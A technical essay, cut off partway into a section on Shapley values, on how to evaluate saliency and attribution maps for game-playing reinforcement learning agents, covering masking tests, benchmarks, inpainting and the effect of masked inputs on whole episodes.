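Suppose an Enduro agent steers left with probability 0.9 because a car blocks its lane. Divide the frame into four equal parts: the car, the road edge, the score display and the sky. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B wrongly puts the score display first, followed by the car, the road edge and the sky. With invented outputs, the curves could look like this:

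| Share of the frame masked or uncovered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

Map A correctly gets the better result on both scores. Suppose the tester masks with random noise, and noise in the sky disrupts the network so much that the probability of steering left is 0.2 whenever the sky is covered. A map that ranks the sky first then gets a deletion area of 0.29, which is better than map A's 0.31, although the agent never uses the sky to decide where to steer.

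### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran what they describe as the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are for deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN) for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The benchmark includes occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, LIME and RISE. RISE applies many random masks to the frame and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that leave it visible. LIME switches whole segments of the image on and off, and they tried three ways of dividing the frame into segments.

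They used only insertion curves because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods produce their maps. Each step uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame. They ran every test on 1,000 states per game with two masks, one black and one of random noise. Most Atari backgrounds are close to black, so a black mask works roughly like deleting objects from the screen.

They also measured two outputs, to separate the value of the situation from the choice of action. The first is the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the unmasked frame. The second is an estimate of the advantage,

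$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a'),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This differs slightly from the usual definition, which compares an action with the policy's average behaviour. A DQN nearly always takes its highest-valued action, so by the usual definition the chosen action's advantage would always be close to zero. Comparing it with the plain average of all actions avoids this.

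Perturbation methods have many settings, such as the size and colour of the patch, and researchers often adjust them by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations on a small, varied set of states. From those that took no more than about three seconds per map, they kept the settings that scored best on the insertion tests. A poor result is therefore unlikely to be due to carelessly chosen settings.

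Even so, no method did well on all four combinations of mask and output. With black masks, occlusion was among the best for the Q-value, while SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout. Both did poorly with noise. The tuning had chosen black patches for both methods, so the researchers ran them again with grey patches for occlusion and blur for SARFA. Here are Huber and colleagues' average insertion areas for two of the games, where higher is better:

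| Game, method and output | Mask in the test | Map made with black patches | Map made with grey patches or blur | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion, Q-value | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | Noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite, occlusion, Q-value | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | Noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA, advantage | Black | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
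| | Noise | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, SARFA, advantage | Black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| | Noise | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Occlusion can be one of the best methods or no better than a random map, depending on the colour of its patch and the mask used in the test. Occlusion and the test alter the network's input in much the same way. Black occlusion finds the places where a black patch lowers the Q-value, and an insertion test with a black mask then gives the map a higher score for uncovering those places early. Grey patches may do well in the noise test because noise spread evenly between black and white averages to mid-grey. Researchers often choose blur to avoid depending on a particular colour, but it also did well with noise and poorly with black.

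The sizes of the scores are also odd. Each Q-value curve ends at 1, the value for the real frame, so a curve that climbs towards 1 has an area below 1. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, an area of 5.65 means that the Frostbite agent valued partly masked frames, on average, more than five times as highly as the real one. Dividing by small Q-values in some states may exaggerate this figure. Still, a map can score highly in this test by uncovering pixels in an order that makes the network's Q-values far too high.

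The researchers found a related problem when they rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1. The spread of the scores became very large, which they attribute to agents sometimes giving a fully masked frame a higher value than the original. In those cases, rescaling turns the curve upside down.

In two games, random maps scored higher than every method in the original comparison when the test masked frames with noise and measured the advantage. The margins were tiny, at 0.40 against 0.38 in Frostbite and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders. The standard deviations were about 1.2 and 4, so even with 1,000 independent states the averages would be uncertain by about 0.04 and 0.13. These results are better read as ties, but that still means no method clearly beat a random map. With grey patches or blur, occlusion and SARFA clearly beat the random maps in Frostbite. In Space Invaders they were ahead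 by about 0.15, which is still within the statistical uncertainty.

The distinction between the two outputs, action and value, was more consistent than the overall ranking. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they inspected for Ms. Pac-Man marked the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. They conclude that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general, and advise researchers to decide first whether they want to explain the action or the value, and which kind of perturbation is meaningful in their game. For example, SARFA with black patches is suited to finding which objects on a Ms. Pac-Man screen affect the choice of action.

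### Randomising the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, randomising the network's weights should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test attribution maps for image classifiers in 2018. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and redraws the map, then also randomises the layer below, and so on down the network. If the maps barely change, they can't depend much on the learned weights. The test itself uses no mask, so its result doesn't depend on whether two masks match.

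Huber and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 states from each game, using three measures of how similar two maps are. Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when they randomized the output layer. This is a serious flaw, because the output layer determines the agent's decision most directly. The researchers then changed one part of the blur method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the weights.

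Some algebra helps to explain this. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer of the network, and let $W$ be the weights of the output layer. The Q-values then change by $W\Delta h$, and the blur method's score is half the squared length of that vector. If $W$ consists of independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ actions, the average score is

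$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right] = \tfrac12\, n\sigma^2\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2.$$

So even with random output weights, the map tends to be bright wherever a blur disturbs the hidden layer. If the trained weights also respond to most of those disturbances, the trained and random maps look alike. The change in a single Q-value can be positive or negative and depends on one row of weights, so replacing the weights scrambles a map of that change. This also supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the blur method takes every action into account when it is supposed to explain one.

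The randomisation test can raise false alarms. LIME's maps stayed similar on one of the three measures, which compares edges, because all of its maps for a given frame use the same segments and so have the same edges whatever the weights are. The other two measures showed no problem. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works. Occlusion with black patches passed but did no better than a random map in several of the noise tests. Huber and colleagues therefore use randomisation to find methods that do not work at all, not to rank methods.

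### What the output on a masked frame reflects

The usual objection to masking is that a tester can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input changed the output. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this objection is too weak. It says that, for one particular trained network, replacing the features clearly caused the change. For the masked input to have been familiar, the network would have needed different training data, which would have made it a different network.

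Hase and colleagues object that the score doesn't mean what people take it to mean. People expect an attribution to show how the network has learned to treat features as evidence for a decision. But a network has learned nothing about inputs unlike any in its training data. Its output on them depends largely on its prior (the assumptions built into its design and training settings) and on the random seed that set its initial weights and the order of its training data. They call an explanation that relies on these outputs "socially misaligned", because it conveys something other than what people think it conveys. They make the same argument about scores that evaluate explanations.

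Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol and subtracting the model's output for the symbol from its output for the word. The symbol never appeared in training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive. If one gives the mask symbol 50% and the other 90%, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though both models give the same output for every real word.

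An insertion test on an Atari agent has the same weakness. Every curve starts from the agent's output for a screen of solid black or pure noise, and the agent never had to learn a sensible value for either. This would explain how an agent can value such a screen more highly than a real game. It also suggests that rankings could change from one seed to another. Huber and colleagues trained only one agent per game, so they could not measure how much rankings change. Repeating the test on several agents that play equally well would measure this with fairly little compute.

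The counterpoint about a fixed network still matters because noise over the sky does change what the Enduro agent does, and an engineer worried about a faulty camera would want to know that. Scores on masked frames can support claims about how a particular agent reacts to a particular kind of damage, but they are much weaker evidence about what the agent uses when its input is intact. To address this, Hase and colleagues train the network on masked inputs as well, which lowered their text classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average.

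Testers can also measure how badly a mask distorts the output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a check for classifiers that compares how often each class is predicted on intact inputs and on inputs with random features masked. The same comparison would work for an agent's actions. If an Enduro agent brakes on almost every half-masked frame, regardless of what the mask hides, the mask itself is probably causing much of the effect.

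### Maps made to score well

Some newer methods train a second network to draw the maps and reward it for doing well on tests like these. *Learn to Rank* does so for image classifiers, using smoothed versions of the deletion and insertion scores as the training goal. For agents, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, present a method called VisionMask. It draws a map $m$ with values between 0 and 1 and mixes the frame $s$ with a fixed fill $r$:

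$$s' = m \odot s + (1-m)\odot r.$$

VisionMask learns to draw maps for which the agent still chooses its original action on $s'$ but favors no action when only the rest of the frame is visible. Zuo and colleagues tested it on four 2D video games, the 3D shooter VizDoom and a driving simulator. It beat all five rival methods on deletion, insertion and accuracy scores, except that RISE had a slightly better deletion score in Super Mario Bros.

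Accuracy here is the share of frames on which the agent chooses the same action for $s'$ as for $s$, which is very close to VisionMask's training objective. Maps that are bright almost everywhere also score well, because they leave most of the frame visible. RISE's maps in Enduro are almost uniform, and Zuo and colleagues write that they contain little information, yet their accuracy is 90.3%.

The choice of fill also affects these scores. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask had an insertion score of 67.5% with the background as the fill and 51.7% with black. But black gave the better (lower) deletion score, 16.8% against 20.4%. In the driving simulator, all six methods had deletion scores between 19.8% and 20.9%. Differences that small are hard to interpret without a random map for comparison, which the study doesn't include.

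Plainly wrong maps can score highly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution built by Poppi and colleagues that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. The review also found that insertion, deletion and two related tests ranked methods in different orders.

Comparing each map with maps that ignore the network is a partial safeguard. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors of AI-generated photographs, requiring each map to beat random noise, a blob in the centre of the image and a drawing of the image's edges. One detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no attribution method beat a random map for it. For a detector that reacted to the edits, 12 of 17 maps beat a random map.

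Whether a ranking exists can therefore depend on the model under test, and for an agent it probably also depends on the state. On an empty road in Enduro, every advantage is close to zero, so any ranking by advantage is mostly noise. An average over 1,000 states mixes such frames with the few in which the agent's choice of action matters. Reporting the scores separately for states where one action is clearly best would make them more informative.

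### Filling the gaps with generated content

If crude masks cause the trouble, one response is to use an inpainting model, which fills the hidden region with realistic new content that matches the rest of the image. An earlier study, *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024), found that attribution maps for masked images highlighted the masked pixels themselves, while maps for inpainted images did not.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) builds a test for image classifiers around this idea. The test uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the image as the class that the classifier rated second most likely. If the map marks the regions behind the original answer, the classifier should switch to that second class. A switch to any other class doesn't count, which rules out many of the strange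 answers that crude masks produce, such as "jigsaw puzzle". The test then computes a new map for the altered image and lowers the score if this map highlights areas outside the redrawn region that the original map had not linked to the second class.

To compare the tests, Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between real attribution methods and random maps. On three convolutional networks, the gap was 0.49 to 0.69 with inpainting and 0.07 to 0.43 with deleted, blurred or averaged pixels. On a fourth network, a vision transformer, blurring and averaging did about as well as inpainting.

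A wide gap shows that a test can distinguish real maps from random ones, but not that it ranks the real ones correctly. Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly, so the inpainting test first averages each map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This may put finely scattered maps at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the classifier. SmoothGrad, which produces such maps, ranked first on the crude tests for all the convolutional networks but not on the inpainting test. Cohen and colleagues think the crude tests overrate it. They may be right, but their results do not rule out that the averaging lowered its rank. They also report that 22 people strongly preferred the maps that the inpainting test favoured, which is evidence that those maps are plausible to people rather than faithful to the classifier.

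Realistic filling can also fail. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used inpainting to produce maps and found that the inpainter sometimes restored the object it was supposed to remove. In one photograph, a few leftover pixels at the edges of some rose hips were enough for it to paint the rose hips back in. When this happens, the classifier's confidence barely changes, so the object looks unimportant. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels solved the problem in their example.

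The paper also compared how realistic the fills were, scoring them by distance from real images (lower is better). A recent inpainter scored 6.7, flat patches of average colour scored 30.5, and an older inpainter scored 56.5, so generated fills are not always more realistic than flat patches.

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) identifies two further risks. The result may reflect what the inpainter tends to draw, and the inpainter may alter parts of the image outside the mask. The researchers tested for the first risk by repeating their experiment with a very different inpainter, and their main finding held.

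Generative models may also improve attribution maps less than they seem to. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, studied methods that add up a network's gradients along a path from an uninformative image to the real one. Several recent versions use a generative model to keep the images along the path realistic. Replacing these paths with straight lines from random noise worked as well or better, and averaging over several noise images worked best overall. Their comparison used deletion and insertion scores, among others.

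All of this work concerns image models, and nobody appears to have ranked attribution methods for an agent with an inpainting test. VisionMask's evaluation still uses a fixed fill. The closest work on agents is *SAFE-RL* (2024), which trains a generator to alter a state so that the agent chooses a different, specified action. A saliency map guides the generator, and training penalizes changes outside the map's bright regions. *SAFE-RL* uses these edits to explain the agent's choice, but they could also test the map. If the agent switches actions no more often when the map guides the edits than when a random map does, the map has not located what the decision depends on. The generator would have to keep the four stacked frames consistent, since a ball that moves impossibly between frames is as unfamiliar to the agent as a grey square.

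## How does masking one input change the rest of the episode?

A recorded-state test stops once the network produces its output, so a changed action never has consequences. In a real game, the agent has to continue from the state that action leads to. A formula from reinforcement learning theory gives the exact amount of expected return the agent loses by playing with a mask. It also shows how much of that loss a tester can estimate from saved frames and how much appears only when the game continues.

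### The performance difference lemma

Let $m$ be a fixed mask, such as a grey square over the road ahead. An agent that sees only masked frames follows the policy

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid m(s)).$$

The masked policy $\pi_m$ uses the same network as $\pi$, but it is a different policy because it may choose a different action in the same state. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of $\pi$ from the start of the game.

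Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formula for the difference in return between any two policies. It is now called the performance difference lemma. For a masked agent it reads

$$J(\pi_m) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_m},\; a \sim \pi_m}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

Here $d^{\pi_m}$ is the masked agent's visitation distribution, with less weight on later steps:

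$$d^{\pi_m}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi_m).$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns an average per step into a total. It is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The formula uses the original policy's advantages, which are calculated as if the agent continues without a mask after the action. But it evaluates them at the states the masked agent visits.

The proof is short. Follow the masked agent through one game, and at each step compare what happened with what the original agent would have expected:

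$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

For a given state and action, the average of $\delta_t$ is $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Now add up the differences over the whole game, discounting the later ones. Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t = G_0 - V^\pi(s_0).$$

The right-hand side is the masked agent's return minus the return the original agent would expect from the same start. Averaging over many games gives the lemma.

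Nothing in the proof depends on why the two policies differ. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023), for example, applies the lemma to policies that see only part of the state. If the agent has a memory or receives a stack of frames, the state has to include them. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) gives a version for games with a fixed number of steps $T$. Without discounting, it is a plain sum:

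$$J(\pi_m) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t, a_t \sim \pi_m}\left[A_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The advantage now depends on the step $t$, because a mistake near the end has less time to do damage.

### What saved frames leave out

Let $\bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi_m(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$ be the average advantage of the masked agent's actions in state $s$. Adding and subtracting the average of $\bar A$ over the original agent's states splits the lemma into two parts:

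$$J(\pi_m) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\bar A(s)\right]}_{\text{loss in familiar states}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_m}}\left[\bar A(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\bar A(s)\right]\right)}_{\text{effect of state shift}}.$$

Saved frames from ordinary play are a sample of the original agent's states, so a recorded-state test can in principle estimate the loss in familiar states. Kakade and Langford call the average inside that term the policy advantage. The effect of state shift, which is always zero for a classifier, depends on states that the saved frames may not include.

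Most recorded-state tests do not collect enough information to estimate even the loss in familiar states. The average advantage can also be written as

$$\bar A(s) = \sum_a \left(\pi_m(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\right) Q^\pi(s,a),$$

so the tester needs to know how much the mask changes the probability of each action and also what each action is worth. A count of changed actions gives a harmless swerve on an empty road the same weight as a swerve into another car.

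Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on the effect of state shift. They wanted to train agents such as robots without letting any one update make the policy much worse or less safe. Let $D(s) = \tfrac12\sum_a|\pi_m(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)|$ measure how far the mask changes the action probabilities in a state, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest value of $|\bar A(s)|$ in any state. Then

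$$\left|\text{effect of state shift}\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D(s)\right].$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because a changed action can alter every later state, and the agent can lose up to $\varepsilon$ in each one. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a bound of the same form for games of finite length.

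The average of $D$ is easy to measure on saved frames. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, it is the share of frames in which the mask changes that action. But the bound is informative only when the mask changes far fewer than 1% of actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1% of actions changed, the bound is $198\varepsilon$, and the effect could never exceed $200\varepsilon$ anyway, since $\bar A$ always lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With 0.01% changed, the bound is about $2\varepsilon$. The tester also has to know $\varepsilon$, which is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

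### An error rate of 1%

A simplified driving game shows how much the same error rate can reduce total reward. The game lasts 100 steps, with no discounting. The unmasked agent drives perfectly. The masked agent takes a wrong action 1% of the time when it is on the road.

Suppose each error loses the agent one point, and the agent then corrects it whether or not the input is masked. The expected loss is $100 \times 0.01 = 1.0$.

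Now suppose an error breaks the car, which costs one point on that step and on every later step, no matter who is driving. The probability that the car has broken by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37.2.$$

In a third version, an error puts an undamaged car on the grass, where it loses one point per step. The unmasked agent would immediately steer back onto the road. The masked agent can't see the road and stays on the grass until the episode ends, so it also loses 37.2 points on average.

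A tester who counts changed actions in saved frames gets 1% in all three versions. Weighting each error by its advantage helps in some cases but not in others. If the car breaks at step $t$, the error costs $101-t$ points, so the estimated loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}0.01\,(101-t) = 50.5.$$

This estimate is too high because it counts the full loss from a broken car for every error, although a car can only break once. In the version with the grass, the estimate is only 1.0. Each error has an advantage of −1 because the original agent would return to the road immediately. The saved frames contain no examples of driving on the grass, so they don't show that the masked agent can't get back.

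| Who can recover from an error? | Actions changed in saved frames | Loss estimated from saved frames | Actual loss | Part due to state shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the masked and the unmasked agent | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Neither (broken car) | 1% | 50.5 | 37.2 | −13.3 |
| Only the unmasked agent (grass) | 1% | 1.0 | 37.2 | 36.2 |

State shift can therefore make the real loss either smaller or much larger than the estimate from saved frames.

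The loss also depends on the length of the game. In a game of 10 steps, the broken car and the grass each reduce the score by about 0.53 points. In a game of 100 steps, that loss is about 70 times larger, while the loss from errors that both agents can correct rises only tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0. When errors are rare, the loss without recovery is roughly $pT^2/2$, where $p$ is the error rate and $T$ is the number of steps.

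Researchers had already found this quadratic growth in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner with an error rate of $p$ in the expert's states can make as many as $pT^2$ mistakes in $T$ steps. After one mistake, the learner may face situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. In a masking test, the unmasked agent corresponds to the expert and the masked agent to the learner. The quadratic figure is a worst case, and it can't hold for very long games, because an agent that loses at most one point per step can't lose more than $T$ points. Ross and Bagnell tested remedies on learners that played a 3D racing game and a version of Mario Bros. from screen images.

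One remedy in imitation learning is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. A tester can easily adapt this to a masked rollout. The game still draws the complete frame, so the tester can feed it to a second copy of the network and record how often the two copies choose different actions. In the version with the grass, they would disagree on about 37% of steps, compared with 1% in the saved frames.

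### Three masking protocols

A tester can mask the input in saved frames, at a single step before letting the game continue, or at every step. These protocols measure different parts of the lemma.

Masking saved frames shows how the agent's choices change in familiar states. It takes little computation and needs only the network and a set of frames. To turn the changes into an expected loss, the tester also needs the value of each action, and the network's own value estimates may be wrong.

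Masking the input for a single step directly measures how the resulting action affects return. The tester loads a saved state, lets the agent choose one action from the masked frame, then removes the mask and lets it finish the game. A second run starts from the same state without the mask. The average difference in return between the two runs is $\bar A(s)$, because the original policy makes every later decision. Averaging $\bar A(s)$ over the states the original agent visits gives the loss in familiar states without using a value network. If the agent sees a stack of four frames, the tester has to replace the masked frame with the clean one after the first action, or the mask will affect four decisions.

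This protocol can require many games. Kakade and Langford estimate the policy advantage similarly, by stopping the agent at a random step, making it take a random action and letting it play on. In Enduro, which has nine actions, their worst-case formula would require about six million games for an estimate accurate to 1% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. A tester can use far fewer games by running only the states in which the mask changes the action and by using the same random events in both runs.

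Masking every step measures the whole difference $J(\pi_m) - J(\pi)$, including state shift. This is the right test for finding out what would happen if a sensor failed permanently. But it gives the same loss for the broken car and the grass, and the single-step test gives the same loss for the grass and for errors that both agents correct. Using both tests distinguishes all three cases, and the gap between their results is the effect of state shift. Similarly, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek's local Shapley explanations of the return hide a feature in one state, while their global ones hide it in all states.

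A middle option is to mask each step with a small probability $\alpha$. Kakade and Langford analysed this kind of mixture as a way to improve policies in cautious steps. The loss in familiar states is proportional to $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$, their upper bound on the harm from state shift is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$, because the agent has to make one masked decision to reach a new state and another to lose something there. If doubling a small $\alpha$ more than doubles the loss, errors are compounding.

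These protocols can isolate the effect of state shift. But because they all still show the agent a masked frame, they can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a strange-looking patch.

### What published tests have measured

Published tests rarely hide features while the game continues. The evaluation of VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues' method for training a network to draw saliency maps, masks features only in saved frames. Each test set has between 969 and 1,993 frames from the agent's ordinary play. The study measures how often the action stays the same and how its probability changes, but does not report the agent's return under the mask.

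In Enduro, the agent chose its usual action in 98.7% of frames when it could see only the region that VisionMask highlighted. If changes in action occurred independently at that rate, the agent would have only a 27% chance of making 100 decisions without one. In the shooter VizDoom, where the agent chose its usual action in 87.8% of frames, the chance falls to 27% after ten decisions. Whether these changes would hurt the agent depends on the advantages of the changed actions and on whether the agent could recover, and the study measured neither.

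Zuo and colleagues also erase individual objects and consider where the new action would lead. In one Enduro frame, erasing a blue car changed the action from moving left to moving left while accelerating. They point out that the new action could cause a collision with the blue car in the original game. Continuing the game would have shown whether it did. Removing the car from the game itself would be a different test from erasing it on the screen.

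Two other methods, EDGE and StateMask, do test the effect on a game's outcome, but they rank time steps rather than features. Cheng and colleagues describe both in their survey, and Cheng also led the work on StateMask.

| Method | What the test changes | Does the game continue? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | Pixels in saved frames | No | The chosen action and its probability |
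| EDGE | The agent's action at selected time steps | Yes | The agent's performance |
| StateMask | The agent's action at selected time steps | Yes | The final reward |

EDGE (Guo et al., 2021) fits a statistical model to recorded games to estimate how each time step contributed to the final reward. To test these estimates, Guo and colleagues took games the agent had won and forced it to choose poor actions at the steps the model rated as critical. The agent's performance dropped sharply after a few of these interventions.

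StateMask (2023) trains a second network while the agent plays. This network selects when to replace the agent's action with a random one and is rewarded for leaving the final result unchanged. Steps where a random action does little harm count as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues report that attacking only 10% of time steps, chosen using this network, could reduce the agent's reward substantially.

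StateMask changes the agent's action and leaves the image intact, although the survey describes it as "blinding" the agent. This avoids one confound, because the agent never sees a grey patch. But the test then measures when a decision mattered, not what information the decision used. By the lemma, the immediate effect of a random action on expected return is its average advantage. Just before a collision, a random action lowers expected return sharply, whether the agent was watching the other car, the edge of the road or the score. A driver who can't see the speedometer also doesn't start steering at random, so a random action is a poor imitation of what an agent does when it lacks one piece of information.

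One experiment with EDGE hid features during play. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated two-player game, an opponent can confuse the agent, for instance by pretending to fall. When Guo and colleagues hid these movements from the agent at the critical time steps, its win rate rose significantly. The movements clearly mattered to the agent, but a test that counts only drops in performance would have missed their effect.

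Cheng and colleagues describe the usual way to compare explanation methods in such tests. The tester masks the pixels or time steps that each method rates most important, using the same number for every method, and the method with the largest drop in performance is judged best. A companion test removes the parts that the method rates as unimportant and checks that performance hardly changes. This procedure lacks two useful controls.

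The most basic control is a random mask of equal size. If hiding the top-ranked 5% of pixels halves the return, and hiding a random 5% does too, the ranking explains none of the loss. The random mask should have the same shape and colour as the real one and move similarly across the screen, since scattered pixels and a solid square disturb a network differently. For methods that rank time steps, the equivalent control is the same number of randomly chosen steps.

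The other control is to measure how unfamiliar the visited states are, since the return alone does not show this. Cheng and colleagues raise a related problem with methods such as EDGE that learn from recorded games. These methods depend on the recordings for their accuracy, which limits how well they can rate "unseen states".

### Can a trained agent recover from an error?

In the driving example, how serious an error was depended mostly on whether the agent could recover. A trained agent's ability to recover depends on its training as well as on the game. An agent that rarely makes mistakes during training gets little practice at correcting them.

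Witty and colleagues, studying agents that play Amidar, divide states into those an agent visits in normal play, those it could reach by playing differently, and those it can't reach from the usual start however it plays. Their agents mostly stood still on boards with segments already filled in, but those boards are unreachable. A mask could not have led an agent there, so we can learn little about state shift from that result. The relevant states are those an agent could reach but normally doesn't.

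The researchers produced such states in three ways. In some games, the agent played normally for 100 to 900 steps and then took 10 or 20 random actions. In others, it took over midway through another agent's game. It also took over from people. Four players recorded 30 games each, and the researchers drew starting states from 75 of the longer recordings.

The agent always overestimated how well it would do from unfamiliar states. In its normal games, its estimates had small errors and were too high about as often as too low. Across the experiments, it earned the least reward where it overestimated most. It failed worst in unreachable states, but it also had trouble in reachable ones. The clearest evidence comes from a second agent, whose training games each began with 50 random actions. When both agents took over from human players, the second earned almost twice as much reward as the standard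 agent. The starting states were equally difficult for both, so much of the standard agent's poor result must come from its narrower experience.

*Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation for such failures. An agent that learns only from states on the best route can pick up patterns that happen to hold there. In the paper's example, the background colour is correlated with the right move along that route, so an agent that learns to follow the colour does well until it leaves the route. Training on more of the reachable states makes this less likely, because the agent sees the same correct move against different backgrounds. This matters for attribution because an error caused by a masked frame can take the agent off its usual route, where following the colour may lead to further mistakes.

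Witty and colleagues tested only deep Q-networks playing Amidar, where an agent can succeed by memorising a route, so their agents may be more fragile than most. The improvement from 50 random actions suggests that varied training can make an agent much better at recovering.

Comparing agents by their masked rollouts is risky because agents may differ in how well they recover from errors. Two agents may rely on a feature equally and make the same errors when a tester hides it, but the one with broader training recovers and loses far less, so the feature would seem less important to it. Comparing different features for the same agent is safer, although the errors caused by hiding one feature may still be harder to correct than those caused by hiding another.

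The overestimates are another reason to measure advantages by playing the game out. A tester who reads the advantages from the agent's value network during a masked rollout would probably underestimate how much trouble the agent was in.

Witty and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar the test states were. They recorded the activity of the network's last layer in those states and calculated its distance from the activity in training states. The agent did worst in the groups of states furthest from its training. In a masked rollout, a tester could calculate this distance at each step for both the masked frame and the complete frame. A large distance for the complete frame would mean that the state itself was unfamiliar. If only the masked frame were far from the training data, the mask would be the more likely cause. The measure can miss some problems because a network may respond to a new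 state as if it were familiar, which makes the distance small even when the agent is about to make a mistake.

Their method of handing over a game in progress gives a more direct check. The tester lets the masked agent play for a while, removes the mask, and compares the return from that point with what the agent normally earns from the same stage. If the agent recovers, as it would on the grass, the mask was still causing the trouble. If it doesn't, either the damage is permanent or the agent doesn't know how to play from there. An agent with more varied training can help decide between these explanations. If it does well from the same states, the game was still winnable and the original agent hadn't learned how to win from there.

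## Can hidden features be replaced with values the agent would expect?

The masking protocols described so far all show the agent an altered frame. A tester can avoid this by filling in the hidden features with values from the agent's own experience. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduces SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a method based on this idea. SVERL combines a rule for sharing credit among features with a rule for what the agent does when some of them are hidden. The 2025 framework of Beechey and colleagues, the source of the road sign examples above, extends SVERL.

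### Sharing credit among features

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the credit-sharing rule in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions. Let $v(C)$ be what a coalition $C$ achieves. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which $v$ rises when that player joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

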